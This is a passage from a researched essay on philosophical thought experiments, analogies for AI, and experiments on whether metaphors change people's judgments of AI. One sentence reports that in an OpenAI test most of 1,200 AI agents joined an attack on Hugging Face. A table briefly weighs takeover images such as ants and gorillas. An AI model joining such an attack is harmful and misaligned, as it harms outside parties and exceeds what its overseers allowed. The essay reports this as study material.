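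In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's general argument. In his version, recipes are purely syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because a cook who follows a recipe acts on real ingredients, and a computer running a program also does something physical. Searle could accept the parody and say that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter, just as he thought a mind depends on what a brain is made of. The two sides then disagree about whether a mind is more like crumbliness or more like addition, which a calculator can do whatever it is made of.

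Norton's critics object that real experiments can also be rewritten as arguments, and nobody thinks that makes the experiments unnecessary. They also ask where the premises come from. Searle's second premise comes from imagining yourself at work in the room. Rewriting the story as an argument shows which premise depends on this intuition, but doesn't remove the intuition.

### Equal and opposite cases

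Paul Thagard proposed that for every thought experiment in philosophy there is an equal and opposite one. Pinker, for example, cited a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The aliens are as sure that meat can't think as Searle was that water pipes can't understand.

A more famous pair of thought experiments concerns Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined her seeing a red tomato and learning what red looks like, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. In Dennett's version, someone shows her a bright blue banana, and she says at once that it's a trick, because the physical facts she knows include how each colour would affect her.

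Thagard's *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014) accepts that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses or expose flaws in a theory, but denies that they are evidence for one. Evidence should be reliable, repeatable and causally influenced by the world. Fehige and Stuart's *Introduction* (2014) to the journal issue containing the paper summarises Thagard's view that the brain fits a story to what the person already believes and produces a feeling that a claim is true or false. How accurate this feeling is depends on the person's experience of the subject, and Thagard thinks philosophers almost always lack the right kind of experience.

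Opposite cases aren't enough to discredit the whole method. Norton points out that two arguments with contradictory conclusions can't both be sound, so we should look for the mistake in at least one of them. The cases also aren't always equally convincing, since people resist Dennett's conclusion about Mary more than Jackson's. But a less convincing case can still be useful if it is plausible enough to raise a reasonable doubt, as the story about meat does about whether to trust our reaction to pipes.

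### In defence of imagined cases

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks critics make thought experiments sound stranger than they are. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he retells a story by the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara. A man sees what looks like smoke and concludes that there is a fire. There is one, but it hasn't started to smoke, and he is looking at a cloud of flies attracted by the meat someone is cooking. His belief is true and reasonable, but he is right by luck, so he doesn't know that there's a fire. Readers can judge this with the same ability they use to judge whether a stranger knows what is in their pockets, and staging the scene with real flies would add nothing.

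Williamson holds that people evolved to imagine possibilities because it helped them act. A traveller who looks at a cliff and imagines each move may find out whether the cliff is safe to climb. He also points out that all reasoning must start from some judgments that people don't consciously infer from others, so nobody can avoid intuition in that sense. Imagined cases can still mislead people, and he recommends combining them with other methods.

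Williamson's account is a good defence of Dharmottara's story, which involves a fire, some flies and an ordinary mistake, but a much weaker defence of the Chinese room at its true scale. If imagination is reliable because people have used it on cliffs and bridges, we should trust it less for a calculation that would take a person 1,270 years. Williamson's and Thagard's accounts lead to similar advice here, though they disagree about thought experiments in general.

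### Do philosophers judge cases better?

Some philosophers have hoped that training makes their judgments more reliable than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of several moral puzzles affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) calls the philosophers' hope the expertise defence and says that later research has confirmed the early finding against it.

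The same two researchers then ran a test more favorable to expertise. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man.

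Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

| Judgment | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
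| Ethics specialists who rated their two boxcar cases equally | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced either effect. Asking people to reflect and consider other wordings roughly doubled the time they took but didn't reduce the effects either, and the researchers said they were surprised.

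Views on general principles may be more stable than verdicts on cases, though the evidence is mixed. In the earlier study, the order of the cases also affected which moral principles philosophers accepted afterwards. In the later one it didn't, and about 60 percent agreed that it's worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, whichever case they saw first.

These experiments concerned ethics, and the researchers left the philosophy of mind for others to test. At least one experiment has dealt with the Chinese room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach tested the "virtual mind" theory in 2005, with negative results. On this theory, which Cole also holds, the program creates a mind separate from the man's. Kaernbach tested whether such a mind exists, not how people judge different versions of the room, so his experiment did not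 test Pinker's suggestion about speed.

### A test for scale

Paul Bartha set out two requirements for arguments from analogy in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The arguer must state how, in the source, the features it shares with the target are connected to the further feature they want to infer. There must also be no known difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

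In arguing for life on other planets, Thomas Reid noted that they orbit the sun, as the Earth does, but he needed to say how orbiting the sun helps life. A natural answer is that sunlight keeps the Earth warm. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, and Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so it gets only about 1/27 as much. Stating the connection between orbit and life shows that distance matters and that "both orbit the sun" is weak support for Reid's conclusion.

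Together with the knobs and Wilkes's warning about background, Bartha's requirements suggest a short test for any image that changes the scale:

1. Name the quantity that the image changes.
2. State the connection that is supposed to lead to the conclusion, and ask whether it depends on that quantity.
3. Restore the quantity, along with anything else that has to change with it.
4. See whether the verdict still stands.

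In the luminous room, the altered quantity is how fast the magnet moves back and forth. The critic's conclusion, that moving a magnet can't produce light, depends on that speed, as Maxwell could point out. Restoring the speed means changing more than the man's effort. If he moved the magnet five centimetres to either side 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, its top speed would be

2π × 5 × 10¹⁴ per second × 0.05 metres ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ metres per second

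or about 500,000 times the speed of light. Something far smaller has to do the moving. An electric charge that moves only a tenth of a nanometre to either side can oscillate this fast at about a thousandth of the speed of light. With enough such charges, the room lights up and the verdict is reversed.

The test can also correct an analogy that makes AI look too large. Amodei's country of geniuses has 50 million inhabitants, and a reader may assume they are 50 million independent minds. This mistake makes little difference when the task is checking a long proof, but it matters when the task is judging which research is worth doing, because copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

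Suppose that the copies estimate how valuable a project will be, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging *n* estimates reduces the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the errors have no overall bias) to a fraction *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* of what it was for one copy. With a correlation of 0.1, this is

0.1 + 0.9/50,000,000 ≈ 0.1

which ten fully independent advisers could match. For this kind of judgment, the country shrinks to a small committee. If different training lowered the correlation to 0.01, it would be worth about a hundred advisers.

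Amodei's warning to governments still holds after the correction. Fifty million copies could do a great deal of harm, and they might be more dangerous than 50 million individuals if they all shared the same fault. But copies don't always act alike. In OpenAI's test, about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack on Hugging Face.

The table applies the test to the other main images. "Open" means that restoring the quantity removes a reason to believe the conclusion but gives no reason to reject it.

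| Image | Quantity altered | Conclusion | Verdict after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Speed | Programs can't understand | Open; the premise about syntax doesn't mention speed |
| Leibniz's mill | Physical size | Machines can't perceive | Open |
| China brain | Size and speed of the parts | Copying a brain's organisation isn't enough for a mind | Open |
| Blockhead | Number of stored replies | Sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence | Stands against a definition, but no such machine could exist |
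| Octopus | Amount and variety of text | Text alone can't prepare a system for new problems | Fails |
| Parrot | Amount of learning | Models can only repeat or recombine phrases | Fails |
| Autocomplete | Parameters and context | Models can't reason or plan | Fails as a prediction about results |
| Blurry JPEG | Degree of compression | Models will make up facts | Stands in part; rates vary widely |
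| Library | Amount of text kept | Models can reproduce what they read | Fails for most books |
| Ants | Gap in ability | People would be helpless | Open; harm without malice needs no such gap |
| Gorillas | Time taken to gain control | Greater intelligence soon brings control | Open |
| Electricity | Speed of adoption | AI's effects will take decades | Plausible for productivity, fails for attacks |

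## Experiments on whether metaphors change judgments of AI

An analogy that misstates the scale of AI can do little harm if it doesn't change anyone's mind. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same facts with different metaphors and comparing their answers. Psychologists call a difference caused only by the wording or metaphor a framing effect. Most of the experiments concern politics, and the later ones found much smaller effects than the first. The experiments on AI have mostly compared wording that makes AI sound human with plainer wording, or compared different names for a system.

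### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, less poverty). Enforcement made up 74 percent of the answers from the beast group and 56 percent from the virus group.

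These answers resembled what people would do about a real beast or virus. The researchers asked 28 other people to imagine a real wild animal preying on a city or a virus infecting one. Everyone who imagined the animal wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, and everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find where it came from and stop it spreading. So the students seem to have carried a way of solving the problem from the metaphor's source to its target, much as Gentner's theory of analogy predicts.

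Four more experiments tested what the effect depends on:

| Where the two groups met "beast" or "virus" | What the researchers counted | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several phrases of the report | Proposals for enforcement | 74% | 56% |
| In one word of the first sentence | Proposals for enforcement | 71% | 54% |
| In a separate task, finding a synonym | Proposals for enforcement | 64% | 65% |
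| In one word of the first sentence | Choosing to look into police or prisons | 40% | 22% |
| In one word of the last sentence | Choosing to look into police or prisons | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about beasts made no difference, and neither did putting the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next. If that is right, calling a chatbot a parrot may affect people more before they learn anything else about it than afterwards.

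Few people noticed the metaphor's influence. When the researchers asked the students which part of the report had mattered most, only 3 percent picked the metaphor, and most picked the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), reported the effect even in people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. Asking people whether the "autocomplete" metaphor has affected their view of AI is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

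### A neighbourhood watch that changed sides

The first experiments compared a description of crime as a beast with one of crime as a virus, but included no description without a metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that began "Crime is a problem", and ran the test four times, once in Dutch with a real city, Almere. Participants ranked five policies, and each person's score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two, from 0 to 2.

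The experiments showed no effect from describing crime as a beast or a virus. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for those who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the version with no metaphor. This experiment is the best evidence, because the first three had only about 250 people each and less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Reading about crime did affect people, whichever version they read. In the second experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

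Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how Steen and colleagues had classified one of the five policies, which was neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the original experiments did, but opinion had shifted. People rated the policy 59 in the earlier research and 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined the largest of Steen's experiments with a new one. In this analysis, 34.0 percent of the beast group put an enforcement policy first, compared with 29.6 percent of the virus group.

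The new ratings give a good reason to reclassify the one answer, but the result is fragile because it depends on that change. Under the old classification, the same combined data suggested the opposite, that the virus metaphor made people favour enforcement.

Another new experiment provides better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better schools. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

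The difference of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the difference in the first experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a single metaphor could divide people more than political party did, but in the 2015 experiment Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times as much as the two metaphor groups. The metaphor probably affects people's views on crime, but only weakly compared with the opinions they already hold.

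### How large the effects usually are

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), which combined the results of many studies, found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude. The choice of language therefore accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in people's attitudes (0.07 squared).

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants in total. It included only studies that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, which ruled out the 2011 experiments on crime but not the four by Steen and colleagues. It reported effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

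One way to picture *d* is to pick one reader of each message at random and ask how often the reader of the metaphor leans further in the direction it suggests. With no effect, the answer is 50 percent. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the results work out as follows:

| Studies or outcome | *d* | How often the metaphor's reader leans further |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.11 | 53% |
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51% |
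| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 56% |
| Effects on beliefs | 0.29 | 58% |
| Effects on attitudes | 0.10 | 53% |

A message can use a metaphorical concept without any metaphorical words. For instance, a news report treats an election as a game if it concentrates on who is ahead in the polls, even if it never says the candidates are "neck and neck". But such a report also gives readers different information from a report about policies, so some of the larger effect of concepts may come from what the messages said about their subject. Calling a language model a parrot in passing is more like the messages tested in the studies of words, while an essay that reasons from the parrot throughout is closer to those tested in the studies of concepts.

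The result for beliefs is the most relevant to AI, since a judgment about what a system can do is a belief. It is also one of the least certain, because it comes from only 23 studies, and the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.46. Brugman and colleagues found no clear effect on what people intended to do.

Even these small averages may be too high. Studies in journals had an average *d* of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, which suggests that journals may have favoured studies that found an effect. But the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and other checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

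### Swapping "think" for "mechanism"

Critics of AI hype often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates" because such words might lead people to overestimate it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language has this effect. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from English speakers in the United States. They kept the 815 from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the reading.

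Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. The researchers had edited the excerpts on each topic into two versions with the same content but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles warning of catastrophe.

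| Text | Readers |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 |
| Warnings of danger | 97 |

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers. They also judged how far testing can make AI safe and whether AI is good for society. Their answers provided 13 measures of opinion.

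The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 means that one hypothesis predicts the data ten times better than the other. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that the wording made no meaningful difference.

When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. Among people who read only about language models, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

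The warnings had a much clearer effect. After reading them, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their views on whether users or developers are to blame for harm, and on whether AI will replace workers, probably stayed much the same. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

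One of these articles suggested that AI's capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, so the warnings included an analogy that makes AI look large. But the warnings also contained many claims about what AI might do, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the analogy from that of the claims.

The warnings group also had no comparison text, so its answers could only be compared before and after. Its questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so part of the change might come from the questions. This doesn't affect the main result, because readers of the human-like and plain wording answered the same questions.

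The experiment rules out a large immediate effect of human-like wording more firmly than a tiny one. Suppose the true effect were a *d* of 0.04, the average for metaphorical words in politics. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by comparing two groups in the usual way, researchers would need

2 × (2.8 / 0.04)² = 9,800 people in each group

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that chance of success. Hou and colleagues had about 360 in each combined group. Measuring everyone's opinions before as well as after reading lowers the number needed, but probably not to a few hundred.

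Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading. People who had read the warnings used more human-like language the second time. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the analysis they call 2.9 weak. They found little sign that human-like wording in the texts made readers write that way.

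### Products and their names

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of whether human-like descriptions of AI increase trust. Emily Bender, who has long warned against such descriptions, helped run it. The researchers invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and a language tutor, and grouped them in eight pairs. For each pair, 954 participants saw one product described in human-like language and the other in plain language. Some chose the product they would rather trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought likely to give its users better results, and some answered both questions.

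When asked about their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description 51.0 percent of the time, which is close enough to 50 percent to be chance. On the other question, they chose it 50.9 percent of the time.

The results varied more by product. People tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the study, although the second round used a different kind of human-like language. In the first round, they tended to prefer plain descriptions of drones. The researchers made 32 comparisons of this kind, and five looked significant, when one or two would be expected to by chance. Some of the differences are probably real, but it would be unwise to rely on any one of them.

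In their comments, participants mostly wrote about the products. One trusted AI more with carrying goods than with carrying people, and another preferred an app that dealt with hobbies to one that dealt with money. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage. So the choice shows which product people preferred, but not whether they trusted either. Hou and colleagues mention a similar result from 2025, when John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy found that calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to how people judged it.

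The name of a system seems to matter when people know little else about it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, collected ten terms that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". Each of 397 people saw one term and rated how complex, familiar, controllable and capable the system was. They also judged whether it would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness.

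In a second experiment, 622 people read about a human manager or a system that either gave a worker a machine part to check or judged his calls with customers. The system was called an "algorithm", an "artificial intelligence", a "robot" or one of three other terms. Across the two experiments, the term affected what people thought the system was like and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

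Langer and colleagues had expected names to influence participants strongly when they have little other information. This may explain why they found effects and Hou and colleagues mostly didn't. Someone given only the word "robot" has to imagine the rest, unlike someone who has just read eight pages about language models. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, images such as the parrot should most affect people who have never used a chatbot or read much about one.

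### A toddler, a professional and a painter

People who try a system can compare it with what they expected. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford asked people to plan a trip using a chatbot. The researchers first described the chatbot to participants by comparing it to a person, such as a toddler or a trained professional. Human operators actually wrote all the replies without knowing which comparison the participant had seen, so the comparison shouldn't have affected the quality of the conversation.

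People were keener to try the chatbot when the comparison suggested more ability. After using it, however, they rated it higher and were more willing to use it again if the comparison had led them to expect less. Describing a system as "just autocomplete" might likewise make people less keen to try it but more favorable towards it after use, though Khadpe's team didn't test that phrase.

Another experiment from 2020 shows that a metaphor can affect who gets credit for AI's work. In 2018, the auction house Christie's had sold a portrait made with AI for about $432,000, and people disagreed about who deserved credit for it. Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the AI behind an artwork to some participants as a tool the artist used, and to others as an agent that created the work. Participants who read the second description saw the AI as more human-like and gave the artist less responsibility.

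Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that human-like wording changed whom people blamed for harm. Epstein's descriptions may have had more effect because they were about who did the work, which was what people were judging. In Hou's experiment, the human-like wording was spread over several pages about other matters.

### The images Americans choose

To learn which metaphors people already use for AI, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) surveyed a representative sample of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted 11,790 usable answers into 20 common types with the help of software that groups text by meaning.

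| AI is like... | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% |
| A brain | 10% |
| A search engine | 9% |
| An assistant | 8% |
| A robot | 8% |
| A computer | 7% |
| A library | 5% |
| A genie | 4% |
| A child | 4% |
| A teacher | 3% |
| A friend | 2% |
| An animal | 2% |
| A god | 1% |
| A thief | 0.5% |

Too few people compared AI to a parrot or autocomplete for either to form its own type, although one person wrote that AI was "a computer predicting the next word". Most Americans apparently don't think first of the images that critics and researchers argue about most. The library and animals are exceptions, though people who chose an animal often had a dog in mind.

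Over the period, the share of human-like images rose by 34 percent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. The images' measured warmth rose by 41 percent and their measured competence fell by 8 percent, although the systems were improving.

Software calculated warmth and competence from the wording of each answer, so both measures are rough. It scored "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Errors like these may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a small change such as the fall in competence deserves some caution.

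People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding people's metaphors and the metaphors' scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21 percent. For willingness to use AI in future, the figures were 10 and 18 percent.

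The images may not have caused the trust. People's experiences with AI may have shaped both their trust and their choice of image. For example, an illustrator who has lost work to AI may distrust it and call it a thief for that reason. Participants also gave their image just before answering the questions about trust, so choosing one may have affected their answers. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause, because each person answered only once. They also advise that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. That advice is reasonable, but the survey didn't test whether following it would change anyone's trust.

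### Researchers on whether models understand

Experts disagree about whether language models understand anything. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael, who had written the essay on Bender and Koller's octopus, and several colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language and computing. They asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Fifty-one percent agreed that it could, and 49 percent disagreed.

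The question was about a model with as much data and computing power as it needs, so the researchers who said no can't have been objecting that existing models were too small. Telling them how much text a model was trained on would not answer their objection. Most were presumably making a claim about what is possible in principle, like Searle's or Bender and Koller's. The answers may have changed since 2022, because those researchers had not yet seen models that hold long conversations or help prove famous conjectures.

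The survey doesn't show whether analogies contributed to the split. People who doubt that models understand may have been convinced by the octopus analogy, or they may like it because they already had doubts. Testing this would require giving researchers different analogies at random and comparing their answers, which none of the AI experiments described above did. Researchers' expertise may protect them less than they would like to think, since trained philosophers' judgments about moral puzzles changed with the order and wording of the cases.

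### Repetition, large audiences and scale

All these experiments involved brief exposure, usually a single text or conversation. Outside the laboratory, people may hear the same comparison for years from journalists, colleagues and companies that sell AI. Its influence could build up, or fade as people use the systems and stop noticing the comparison. The rise in human-like metaphors between 2023 and 2024 fits the first possibility, but it also fits the simpler explanation that chatbots had become more like people to talk to. Following the same people over several years, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, would help distinguish these two explanations.

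An effect too small for most experiments to detect could still matter in a large population. Suppose half of American adults support some restriction on AI, and a phrase shifts opinion by a *d* of 0.04. Support would rise or fall by about 1.6 percentage points, or more than four million of roughly 270 million adults. That could decide a close vote if everyone heard the phrase and the effect lasted. But other phrases would shift some of the same people's opinions in the opposite direction.

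None of the experiments varied scale. Switching from a beast to a virus, or from "thinks" to "mechanism", changes many associations at once, none of them specifically about size, speed or amount of learning. Khadpe's toddler and professional metaphors come closest because they differ in how much each has learned, but they also differ in age, authority and friendliness.

A direct test would compare four groups of people. The first would read that a language model is like a parrot. The second would read the same comparison, along with the fact that the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The third would read only that fact, and the fourth would read neither. Every group would then predict which of several new tasks a particular model could do, such as finding a fault in an unfamiliar program. The researchers could run the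 model on the same tasks and see which group's predictions were most accurate.

The predictions need checking because a framing effect shows only that two groups' judgments differ, not which group is mistaken. There was no correct answer to how Addison should reduce crime, or to how much a person should trust an imaginary legal adviser. With real tasks, researchers could tell whether the parrot metaphor makes people underestimate a model, and whether restoring the scale corrects that error or makes them overestimate the model. Including the number might also have very little effect, just as raising the number of birds from 2,000 to 200,000 hardly changed what people would pay to save them.
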